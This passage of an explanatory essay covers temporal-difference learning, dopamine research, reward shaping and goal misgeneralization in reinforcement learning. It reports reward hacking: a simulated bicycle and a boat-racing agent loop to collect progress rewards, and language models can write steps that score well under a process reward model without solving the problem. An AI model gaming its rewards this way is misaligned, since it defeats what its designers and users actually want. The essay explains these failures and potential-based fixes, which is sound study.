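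Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, only food can strengthen a signal that had no strength before. Under the temporal-difference rule, a move into a state with a high value can also strengthen it, even if the reward is 0. If a trial consists of only one signal and the food, the next state has no value and the two rules give the same result.

The new rule also controls the loop that worried Minsky. Suppose two signals follow each other endlessly without food. If γ is 0.9, the rule pulls the value of each signal towards 0.9 times the value of the other, so both values fall to 0. Signals can therefore pass value to one another but cannot maintain it without reward. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, programs that used this kind of learning later played backgammon and chess at master level.

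### The black square in numbers

Suppose that training with food has given the metronome a value of 1, and that the square starts at 0. Each trial has two steps, from the square to the metronome and from the metronome to the end of the trial, which has a value of 0. There is no food, so the reward is always 0. Let the learning rate α be 0.1 and the discount factor γ be 0.9. On the first trial, the agent makes two corrections:

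- When the metronome follows the square, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The value of the square rises by a tenth of this, to 0.09.
- When the metronome ends without food, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The value of the metronome falls by 0.1, to 0.9.

On the next trial, the metronome's value starts at only 0.9. The error for the square is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.72, so its value rises to 0.162, while the metronome's falls to 0.81. After *n* trials, the metronome's value is 0.9ⁿ and the square's is n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ.

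| Trials without food | Value of the metronome | Value of the square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.162 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.295 |
| 9 | 0.387 | 0.349 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.243 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0.059 |

The square's value peaks near 0.35 on trials 9 and 10, then declines because the metronome no longer has enough value to pass on. From trial 11, the square has a higher value than the metronome that trained it.

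These numbers illustrate the rule and are not a fit to Pavlov's data. Frolov measured the dog's saliva on the tenth showing of the square, but the peak comes at about that point only because α is 0.1. With α at 0.05, it would come around trial 20 and be almost as high, at 0.34. The rule also does not convert values into drops of saliva.

This calculation skips the 15 seconds that Frolov left between the square and the metronome. If the empty gap were a separate state, the square would gain nothing on the first trial and only 0.0081 on the second, because value would move back one state at a time. Many versions of the rule therefore include an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent signals. With it, the agent can correct the square's value directly when the metronome starts, by an amount that shrinks with the time since the square disappeared.

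In the experiment by Muñiz-Diez and colleagues, a new cue also gained and then lost its effect, but it ended up as an inhibitor. The square's value in the table never falls below 0, but it can if the square stays on while the metronome plays and the rule adds the values of simultaneous signals. On the first trial, the square would gain 0.09 when the metronome started and lose 0.109 when both ended without food, leaving it at −0.019. The rule can therefore reproduce Pavlov's finding that an overlapping signal usually becomes an inhibitor.

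The algorithm can also explain why rats still feared a second-order cue after Rizley and Rescorla had extinguished their fear of the original one. If someone plays the metronome alone until it loses its value, the square keeps its own value, because the agent updates the square's value only when the square appears.

### An actor and a critic

Predicting reward is not enough to choose actions, so a common design, the actor–critic, has two parts. The critic learns the value function with the temporal-difference rule. The actor holds the policy, stored as a preference for each action in each state, and usually picks the action with the highest preference. After each step, the critic's error adjusts both parts. A positive error means that things turned out better than expected, so the actor strengthens its preference for the action it just took.

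For example, a rat that has learned that a tone means sugar water might find a lever that plays the tone. The critic gives the tone a value of 1 and the chamber with the lever a value of 0. The first press brings no sugar water, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the rat becomes more likely to press again.

Suppose the sugar water made the rat sick before the rat first saw the lever. The tone's stored value is out of date but still 1, so the first press produces the same error of 0.9. Parkinson's rats, which kept pressing for such a cue, could have learned this way with a reward function that still assigned the cue 0.

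The pressing should not last. If each press plays the tone without sugar water, the tone loses value as the metronome did, and the critic learns to predict the tone. The error reaches 0 on the tenth press and is negative after that, so the preference for pressing rises at first and then falls. Real rats can take longer, as they did in the 2007 experiment by Burke, Franz and colleagues.

The rule also predicts when a cue will fail to reinforce pressing. If one cue comes before another while both have a value of 0, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the earlier cue gains no value. Its value stays at 0 when the later cue is paired with food, because the earlier cue is absent from those trials. As predicted, Sharpe's rats did not press for a noise that had been followed by a tone before the tone was paired with food.

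But those rats looked for sucrose when they heard the noise, which stored values alone cannot explain. Seitz, Blaisdell and Sharpe (2021), in *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine*, describe evidence that devaluing the food weakens this kind of response. Rats therefore seem to follow the chain from the noise to the tone to the food. A model-based program can do the same, because it learns what leads to what and uses this knowledge to plan. The actor and critic described here are model-free, because they store only values and preferences.

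Other findings show the limits of stored values. After Holland and Rescorla devalued food, rats stopped responding to the cue that had come directly before it, although that cue should have kept its value until the rats met it again. Seitz and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Gilboa and colleagues in which the established cue came before the new one instead of after it. Nothing of value followed the new cue, so its value should have stayed at 0, but rats without brain damage learned to respond to it.

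### A stored value or an end in itself

Rigoli cites lever pressing after devaluation as evidence that the cue becomes an end in itself. The actor–critic produces the same pressing with a cue that has no reward of its own.

A stored value also more easily explains why the pressing fades without food. Rigoli could reply that the reward attached to the tone fades too. But a reward that rises when the tone predicts food and falls when it does not would be hard to distinguish from a stored value.

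The actor–critic also fits the morphine experiment by Fernando and colleagues, in which rats pressed the lever more only once their presses produced the safety signal again. Morphine would raise the critic's value for the signal, but the actor's preference for the lever changes only when a press produces the signal and so causes a prediction error.

The distinction is less clear in an agent that plans. Minsky suggested that his reward-predicting unit could judge imagined situations as well as real ones, much as Samuel's program scored positions it had not yet reached. A rat with this ability could use the planning shortcut that Rigoli describes and pursue the tone as a goal, even though the reward function still assigned the tone a reward of 0.

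### Dopamine as a prediction error

The temporal-difference rule became central to neuroscience in 1997, when Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared it with recordings from dopamine neurons in macaques. Dudhabhate and Costa report that 55 to 80% of the recorded neurons behaved much like the error in the rule:

- They fired more when a reward, or a cue for reward, came unexpectedly.
- They did not change their firing when a fully expected reward arrived.
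- They fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive.

The burst of firing at the cue could explain secondary reinforcement. In the temporal-difference rule, an unexpected cue produces an error because it puts the animal in a better state than before, and this error gives value to whatever came just before the cue. But the burst could instead represent the cue's value, which would make it a prediction rather than an error.

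Seitz and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment as evidence that second-order conditioning depends on this burst. The researchers taught 16 rats that a visual cue meant food, then played one of two new sounds before the cue, without giving food. With one sound, a laser silenced the rats' dopamine neurons for 2.5 seconds around the start of the cue, and with the other, the laser came on at a random moment between trials. In a later test, the rats searched for food less during the sound paired with silencing at the start of the cue than during the other.

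This result is consistent with the burst being either an error or a prediction. If the burst represented the value of the visual cue, silencing it would make the cue seem worthless, and the rats would again have nothing to learn from. The researchers could distinguish the two explanations because they had also run a blocking experiment on the same rats, in which they played new sounds together with the visual cue and then gave food. Rats should learn little about these sounds, because the visual cue already predicts the food. If silencing the burst removed that prediction, the food would surprise the rats and they should learn about the sounds.

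The rats learned equally little with and without silencing. They learned more about a control sound paired with a cue that had not predicted food. The burst at the start of a cue therefore seems to act as an error. The effect on second-order conditioning was modest, but another group of rats showed it, and the laser had no such effect on rats whose neurons did not respond to light. The blocking result is less certain because it depends on finding no difference in a small group.

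Later work has added support for the rule. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) describes a brain circuit in mice that appears to compute temporal-difference errors. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025), researchers repeatedly stimulated dopamine neurons in mice when a cue appeared. The cue gained value, and the mice then worked for it, so dopamine could turn a cue into a secondary reinforcer without food.

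### Errors about more than value

Seitz and colleagues report that rats also need dopamine to learn that one cue follows another when neither cue has value, although a pure value signal should be absent in that case. Sadacca and colleagues, in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, found that dopamine neurons respond similarly to cues that rats have experienced with reward and to cues from which rats can only infer that reward will come. The temporal-difference rule gives the second kind of cue a value of 0.

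*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* is the most direct challenge. It reports three experiments in which dopamine neurons were stimulated while rats learned about cues and rewards. The cues did not gain value, but the rats learned more about which event followed which cue. This result is hard to reconcile with the finding that mice worked for a cue paired with dopamine stimulation. The rats were stimulated at moments when a natural prediction error could occur, and according to the paper, earlier experiments had generally not tested learning under such conditions.

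Dudhabhate and Costa list other exceptions. Dopamine neurons can respond when one reward replaces another of similar value, and their response to a particular food drops immediately after that food is devalued. Dopamine neurons that project to different brain regions also behave differently, and many do not signal reward errors at all. Some researchers keep the temporal-difference rule but propose several parallel value functions, each for a different kind of reward. Others think dopamine signals errors in predicting any feature of an event, which would help an animal build a model of which events lead to which.

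ANCCR, short for adjusted net contingency for causal relations, departs further from the rule. In this model, an animal looks back from each reward and learns how often a cue came before it. It then works out how often the reward follows the cue:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

If every biscuit follows a whistle but there are twice as many whistles as biscuits, the chance of a biscuit after a whistle is 1 × ½, or 50%. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) explains that dopamine in ANCCR signals a causal link between two events rather than a prediction error.

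The strongest evidence for ANCCR comes from the timing of rewards. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained thirsty mice with a tone followed by sugar water. Mice with one minute between trials needed about 94 trials to learn, while those with ten minutes needed about 9, so the total training time was almost the same. In the mice with ten-minute gaps, the dopamine response to the tone also appeared in a tenth as many trials.

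A temporal-difference agent with a fixed learning rate would learn about as much per trial in both groups. ANCCR predicts the difference because each reward must have more weight when rewards are rare for the animal to estimate all the frequencies over the same stretch of time. The researchers also ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice still learned slowly when they got only six trials a day, a minute apart, and still learned quickly when they got chocolate milk between widely spaced trials. The interval between rewards of the same kind therefore seems to matter most.

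Mice trained with an hour between trials departed from this pattern. They needed 3.6 trials, while the trend in the other groups predicted 1.3. A temporal-difference model fitted the data much better when the researchers adjusted its learning rate to the interval between rewards, though still less well than ANCCR. The black square is another difficulty for ANCCR, because a dog learns about it while no food arrives. ANCCR has to treat the metronome as an event to be explained in its own right, much as the Rescorla–Wagner rule had to treat it as food.

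Supporters of the two approaches also disagree about the effect of extra rewards, which make a cue less informative. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weakened responses to the cue more when they came without warning than when a second cue preceded them, and took this as evidence that animals predict forward from the cue. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends ANCCR by suggesting that the mice treated the two cues as similar. Every cued reward would then still follow a familiar kind of cue, which would protect what the mice had learned.

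*Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (2024) proposes another alternative, in which learning depends on how much information a cue provides about when reward will come. If food comes once every ten minutes overall but once a minute during a tone, the tone is informative regardless of the number of trials.

How value turns into behaviour is also uncertain. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) found that when extra rewards made a cue less informative, animals' responses to the cue changed with the dopamine signal, not with the value that a temporal-difference model assigned to the cue. A dog's salivation at a square may therefore be a poor measure of the square's stored value. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers to either substantially improve the temporal-difference account of dopamine or abandon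 it.

### Agents that steer by radio cues

Engineers can use the temporal-difference rule whether or not brains do. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) used it to guide four simulated agents, such as drones, that search a building for a radio transmitter. The building is a grid of 24 by 36 one-metre cells. It contains openings such as doors, which the researchers call gates, and areas where the agents lose track of their position because they cannot receive GPS.

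Each agent has an instrumental part, which learns the value of every action in every cell, and a Pavlovian part, which learns the value of each cell with the temporal-difference rule. The agent chooses its next move by comparing scores:

score of a move = learned value of the move + Pavlovian bias

The bias is positive for a move into a gate, negative for a move into an area without GPS, and 0 otherwise. Its size depends on the Pavlovian value of the agent's current cell. The researchers modelled this on Pavlovian–instrumental transfer, a finding from psychology in which a cue for reward changes how readily an animal acts, even if the cue doesn't indicate which action is best. They argue that this effect is hard to explain with a standard actor–critic.

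After 1,200 practice missions, the agents found the transmitter in 31 steps. Shan and colleagues compared several designs, averaging results across 40 simulated runs. The design that combined Pavlovian values with planning settled on an efficient route fastest, after about 200 missions. Agents that planned without a Pavlovian bias also found the transmitter, but their routes touched the edge of the area without GPS, while agents with the bias turned away earlier.

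These results suggest that a bias towards promising places can speed up learning, but they do not show that an agent can discover which places are promising. Shan and colleagues assumed that the agents had already learned what gates and areas without GPS meant. They gave the agents a reward of 8 for entering a gate and −8 for entering an area without GPS, and fixed the direction of the bias by hand. The gates were therefore primary reinforcers for these agents, as "Bravo" was for AIBO. The transmitter and the starting points also stayed in the same places on every mission, so the agents could learn a route by heart. Learned cues should be most useful in an unfamiliar building, which the researchers did not test.

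An agent received a reward of 100 for finding the transmitter, so going through gates 13 times was worth more than completing the mission. The trained agents went straight to the transmitter, but rewards like those for the gates can teach an agent to keep collecting them and never finish the mission.

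## A simulated bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known example of this problem is a program that rode a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried to teach the program to balance the bicycle and ride it to a goal. A program that keeps falling over will rarely reach a distant goal by luck, so they also rewarded it for riding towards the goal, but did not penalise it for riding away.

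The program learned to ride in circles around its starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's explanation that their reward function had rewarded this behaviour. The bicycle earned reward on the half of each circle where it headed towards the goal and lost nothing when it headed away. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got the bicycle to the goal.

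They had borrowed the idea of shaping from animal training. In reinforcement learning, reward shaping means giving extra rewards for progress, in addition to the reward for reaching the final goal. A trainer teaching a dog to spin stops clicking for a turn of the head once the dog turns its body, so the dog can't keep earning treats by turning its head back and forth. The bicycle, by contrast, could collect its reward for progress any number of times.

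### Six laps beat the goal

An invented example shows how strong the temptation is. Suppose a lap takes four steps, two towards the goal and two away. A step towards the goal pays 1 and a step away pays 0. Reaching the goal pays 10, once, and ends the ride. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the first lap is worth 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, and each later lap is worth 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, times as much as the one before. Riding laps for ever is therefore worth

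1.99 / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 50.5

The agent's total reward passes 10 after six laps. If the goal is ten steps away, riding straight there is worth about 18.7, including the ten rewards for progress. The agent would do best to ride most of the way and then start riding laps, because it stops receiving rewards once it reaches the goal.

The loop is worth less to an agent that discounts future rewards more heavily. If γ is 0.9, endless laps are worth only 5.5, which is less than the value of reaching the goal.

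Heading towards the goal is useful only because it leads to the goal, but the bicycle's reward function rewarded it directly. A learned value for that direction would have faded as lap after lap failed to end at the goal, whereas this reward stayed the same because it was written into the reward function.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) made a similar case famous. As Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe it, an agent in a boat-racing game got rewards for hitting targets along the course, and learned to circle through the same targets without ever finishing a lap. (They also have the bicycle circling the goal, but the account that Klassen quotes puts the circles around the start.)

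Designers of bicycle controllers still have to watch for such shortcuts. *CycleRL* (2026) gives its agent a small reward for every moment the bicycle stays up. The rewards for keeping to the right speed and direction are larger, so that the agent does not learn to just stand still.

### A bonus that cancels out

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to reward progress without creating a loop worth riding. The designer gives every state a number, its potential Φ, which might be a rough estimate of how close the state is to the goal. The agent then gets a bonus for each change in potential:

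bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(this state)

They proved that adding this bonus to the reward function doesn't change which policies are best, whatever potentials the designer picks.

The reason is that nearly everything cancels. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes it away. After T steps, only the two ends are left:

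total bonus = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

For the four-step lap, let the potential be 0 at the start, 1 after one step towards the goal and 2 after two.

| Step | Change in potential | Bonus | Bonus after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.9900 |
| 2 | 1 to 2 | 0.98 | 0.9702 |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | −1.01 | −0.9899 |
| 4 | 1 to 0 | −1.00 | −0.9703 |

The last column adds up to 0, so the agent gains nothing by riding laps, however many it rides. A simpler penalty of 1 for each step away would nearly work, but the penalties come later than the rewards and so count for slightly less, which leaves endless laps worth about 1. The γ in the formula removes this remainder.

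One condition is that every state in which an attempt can end must have a potential of 0, a rule that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) repeats from a 2017 paper by Grześ. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero if the ride never ends, but otherwise it stays in the total bonus, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to stop. For example, if one exit gives a reward of 10 and another gives no reward but has a potential of 20, the agent would head for the second. When all final potentials are 0, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀) on every route, and the agent cannot change where it started.

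Under this rule, a bicycle right beside the goal, at a potential of 9, gets a bonus of −9 for reaching it, so a goal reward of 10 shrinks to 1. Reaching the goal is still better than waiting beside it forever by exactly 10, because a waiting bicycle gets 0.99 × 9 − 9 = −0.09 at every step, and these discounted losses also add up to −9.

### Why learned values make good potentials

Klassen points out that the ideal potential of a state is its true value, the total future reward that the best policy would collect from there. If the goal gives a reward of 10 and γ is 0.99, the states one, two and three steps from the goal have values of 10, 9.9 and 9.801. With these values as potentials, moving from three steps away to two earns 0.99 × 9.9 − 9.801 = 0, while moving back earns −0.197. The final step earns 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. Every best move scores 0 and every mistake scores less, so the agent can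 tell them apart before the ride ends.

Nobody knows the true values before training, but a designer can guess them. In an example from Ng, Harada and Russell that Klassen goes through, an agent crosses a grid in which a move goes as intended 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. Each step gives a reward of −1. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives a fair estimate of the number of steps needed, and the potential is minus that number.

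An agent's own value function is another source of guesses, and here shaping meets secondary reinforcement. The shaped reward is then

reward + γ × value of next state − value of this state

which is the prediction error of the temporal-difference rule. In an actor–critic agent, the actor already learns from a reward plus a potential-based bonus, with the critic's values as the potentials. Such an agent earns nothing overall by going round in circles past a tone that predicts food, because each time it leaves the tone behind it gives back what it gained.

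Rigoli's idea of adoption, in which the signal itself enters the reward function, lacks this protection if the signal gives a reward on every visit. Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show how much harm that can do. In the first state, the agent receives no reward and usually has to wait a long time before it can leave. The second is a stepping stone with a reward of −1, where the agent can stay indefinitely. The third is the goal, which gives a large reward and sends the agent back to the start.

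Suppose the wait takes 100 steps on average and the goal gives a reward of 100. A full round takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer, knowing that the stepping stone leads to the goal, changes its reward from −1 to 5. A full round now earns about 1.03 per step, but standing on the stepping stone earns 5 per step. The agent stays there for good, and under the original reward function it loses 1 at every step, the worst possible result.

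Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a small, fixed share of a state's value into its reward leads to this outcome if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. Their proof covers only the three-state example, but they expect the same result wherever the goal is hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to revisit. People who reward a machine by hand can create the same kind of trap, since they tend to reward promising steps. A bonus for the change in value would have avoided the trap, because an agent that stands still would get no bonus.

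### A head start that experience can correct

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives a simpler way to think about the theorem. Many agents store a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the total future reward after taking that action. Wiewiora compared two such agents. One starts with ordinary Q-values and gets the potential-based bonus at every step. The other gets no bonus, but starts with each state's potential already added to its Q-values.

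If the two agents have the same experiences, they make the same corrections throughout training, and the second agent's Q-values stay higher by the potential of the state. That amount is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best, and the two agents behave alike.

A fixed potential is thus a first guess at the values. If the guess is good, the agent heads in the right direction from the start; otherwise it has to unlearn the guess. Similarly, an animal can bring secondary reinforcers from earlier training into a new task, where they guide its first attempts until experience corrects them.

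Unlearning can take a very long time. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that if an agent's initial values are too low, the time it needs to first find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In a predictable environment, the time grows much more slowly if the values are too high, because the agent tries something new whenever a result falls short of them. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can also slow learning by any amount and steer the agent away from useful places. The best policy is still the same, but the agent may not find it in the time available.

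Recent papers disagree about whether the guarantee holds when the potential changes during training, as it does when it comes from a network that is still learning. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds. *Length Value Model* (2026) says it no longer applies directly and recommends a fixed potential.

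Whether the agent can profit from going in circles depends partly on which potential the program uses for the state the agent is leaving. Without discounting, an agent that moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 5 gets a bonus of 5. Suppose training lowers the second state's potential to 2 before the agent returns. If the program uses the new figure, the return bonus is −2 and the round trip earns 3. If it uses the figure from when the agent arrived, the return bonus is −5 and the trip earns 0. Devlin and Kudenko's result requires the second method. Even then, the agent's estimates keep going out of date as the bonuses change. *Reward-Zero* (2026) notes that many modern bonuses come from learned networks or shift over time, which can break the theorem's assumptions and bias what the agent learns.

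### Rewarding a language model's steps

A language model working through a mathematics problem has a similar difficulty to the simulated bicycle, because it may write hundreds of lines before getting a single reward for a correct answer. One remedy is a process reward model, a network trained to score each step of the reasoning. According to *SHAPE* (2026), such networks are expensive because people have to label the steps, and the language model can learn to write steps that score well without solving the problem. Researchers increasingly use rules that estimate progress instead, and several of these rules use potentials.

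*TACO* (2026) does this for models that can call on tools such as a calculator or a search engine. It scores the answer the model would give before and after each tool call, and rewards the difference. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a call that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns 1, a call that does the reverse earns −1, and a call that leaves the score unchanged earns 0. The model gains nothing by calling tools over and over. But the training method rescales rewards across groups of attempts, and the scores only approximate a state's true value, so *TACO* uses the theorem to justify the form of the reward and claims no guarantee for the whole system.

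*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) is similarly careful, using an ideal potential only to illustrate what a good reward should look like, since nobody can compute the true values of unfinished proofs. Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. The ideal potential would rise with each correct line and collapse at the first error, so the model would get credit up to the error, a penalty for making it and nothing afterwards.

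The theorem's condition that final states have a potential of 0 is easy to overlook. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a score for the quality of the reasoning so far as the potential, with a score of 0 for the bare question. The bonuses then add up to the score of the finished response, and the paper presents this as a case of the theorem. But the finished response is a final state with a nonzero potential. Two equally correct responses can therefore earn different totals, so the bonus changes what the model is trained to do. The theorem does not cover this change, though the designers may want it because they care about good reasoning.

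Some step rewards are not designed to meet the conditions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies reward functions that a language model wrote for other agents, and acknowledges that they carry no guarantee. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't reward endless laps, but it can still change which route is best. A bonus that repeats at every step is more dangerous because it can encourage an agent to prolong its attempt, as the rewards for progress did with the bicycle.

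### The agent that ran past the coin

A network can also learn to pursue the wrong goal when its reward function is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past monsters and obstacles to collect a coin. Collecting the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

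Their scores understated the problem, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, found that a standard agent got the moved coin on 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. Another agent, which kept learning in the new levels without any reward information, did turn back for the coin.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, reported that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

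The amount of variety needed depends on the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1% of the available reward, so training barely corrects it. Ordinary training failed to correct this behavior until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of mazes. When a dish marked the cheese's usual place instead of a corner, ordinary training worked with the cheese elsewhere in only 1% of mazes.

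The researchers then had a second program seek out mazes in which the mouse fell far short of the best possible score. The cheese had moved in these mazes, so the mouse encountered moved cheese more often and learned to go to it, even when only 1% of the original mazes had moved cheese. The method still failed if such mazes were too rare for the program to find. It also depends on knowing the best possible score. In a harder game where the program had to estimate that score, one version did worse than ordinary training.

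It is hard to predict which cue an agent will learn to follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes, and most of these agents were trained on one object and then another. Agents still valued features of the first object after training on the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned much less about the new object's other feature.

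That last result resembles blocking, in which a rat that already expects food learns little about an added cue. Brown and Young drew partly on Rescorla's work to build a model of their agents, in which learning slows as the combined value of an object's features approaches a ceiling, much as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. They fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, and it then predicted the choices of agents trained in two. They used a single type of network and trained each agent only once, so other designs may behave differently.

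### Coins, keys and devalued sugar water

An agent that runs past the coin resembles the rats in Parkinson's experiment, which kept pressing a lever for a cue after sugar water had come to make them sick. Both pursue something that used to accompany reward but no longer does. However, the sugar water had lost its value to the rats, while the coin still gave a reward of 10 and had only moved. The rats also had a chance to learn that the sugar water was bad, whereas the agents had no way to learn from their training whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level.

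The compound experiment by González and colleagues is a closer match. Their rats always received a sound and a light together before food, and later hardly worked for the sound alone. CoinRun agents likewise always encountered the coin and the end wall together. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic assigned high values to states near the end of a level, and that a visible coin made no clear difference to those values.

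The actor did not simply follow those values. When the researchers let agents pass through the end wall, the critic assigned the highest value to the spot just before the wall, but the agents ran through the wall all 114 times they reached it. Running right seems to have become something like a habit, as lever pressing for a safety signal did in Fernando's rats.

In another of their games, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, chests outnumbered keys two to one, so picking up every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Like a cue for food, a key comes before the reward and has no value without it, so this case is the closest of these to a secondary reinforcer that is still sought after it stops being useful.

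Even here, the agents' behavior would differ from an animal's over time. A rat's pressing usually fades because it keeps learning during the test. The agents had stopped learning before the test, so they would have kept collecting useless keys however many levels they played.

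## Agents trained by a watching person

A person watching an agent go out of its way for useless keys would see the mistake. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) proposed a way for that person to correct it, called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). TAMER doesn't need a reward function. The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one keyboard key for good behaviour and another for bad. Like the trainer Minsky imagined, this person only has to recognise good performance, so someone who can't fly a simulated helicopter could still train an agent to fly one.

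### From a key press to an action

TAMER repeats three steps:

1. It divides each key press among the agent's recent actions, because people take at least 0.2 seconds to react and a fast agent may have moved on by then.
2. It compares the press with what its model of the trainer predicted, and corrects the model. The model estimates how much the trainer would approve of each action in each situation.
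3. It takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

One of Knox and Stone's test tasks was mountain car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two steep hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. The car acts about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that with each press the trainer was responding to something 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that range equally likely.

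Suppose the model stores a separate prediction for each action in each situation, all starting at 0, and the learning rate is 0.2. The trainer presses the good key, which counts as 1. The model predicted 0, so the error is 1, and each prediction rises by 0.2 × 1 × the action's share of the press.

| When the action took place | Share of the press | New predicted approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds before the press | 0 | 0 |
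| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds before | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds before | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds before | 0.375 | 0.075 |

If the same thing happened again, the model would predict 0.07 for the press, so the error would be 0.93 and the corrections would be slightly smaller. The real model also applied what it learned to similar situations.

The agent doesn't need to try random actions, because if the trainer dislikes what it does, a few presses of the bad key make another action look better, and the agent tries that instead. When the trainer presses nothing, the model doesn't change, because the trainer may be distracted or satisfied.

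Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game of the final run. Knox and Stone list four other learning methods, of which one had reached 5 lines by its third game and the others about none. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. But with more practice, three of the other methods became far better than the human-trained agents, and the best cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games.

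Another 19 people trained mountain-car agents. On average, these agents did better over the first five attempts than a standard learning program tuned for 20 attempts, and about as well afterwards. The five worst trainers produced agents that did somewhat worse than the program. In both tasks, approval helped the agents do better early on, but they could learn from it only what the trainer knew.

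### Why TAMER ignores future approval

A TAMER agent chooses each action using only the approval it expects for that action, which amounts to a discount factor γ of 0. Knox and Stone argue that this is enough because the trainer has already thought about the future. In this sense, approval is closer to a value than to a reward. For example, a chess teacher who nods at a move has considered where it leads, so a pupil who also counted the nods expected for later moves would count the consequences twice.

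The disadvantage is that the trainer has to teach every move. An agent that looked further ahead might need approval only at the goal and could then find a better route than the trainer knew. Knox and Stone (2012) tested this idea in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* by using the approval model from each of the 19 mountain-car trainers as the reward function for agents with different values of γ.

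With γ at 1, the agents never reached the hilltop in the 400 steps allowed, so they got the worst possible score with all 19 models. With γ at 0.99, they got that score with 18 of the models. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models, and all of those agents kept repeating the same movements. With every model, the agents collected more predicted approval per attempt when γ was 1 than when it was 0.

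The agents had fallen into the same kind of loop as the simulated bicycle, because their trainers rewarded them so generously. Of 46 people who had trained Tetris or mountain-car agents, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave mostly reward. When reward is this frequent, some loop of actions is likely to bring the agent more reward than punishment.

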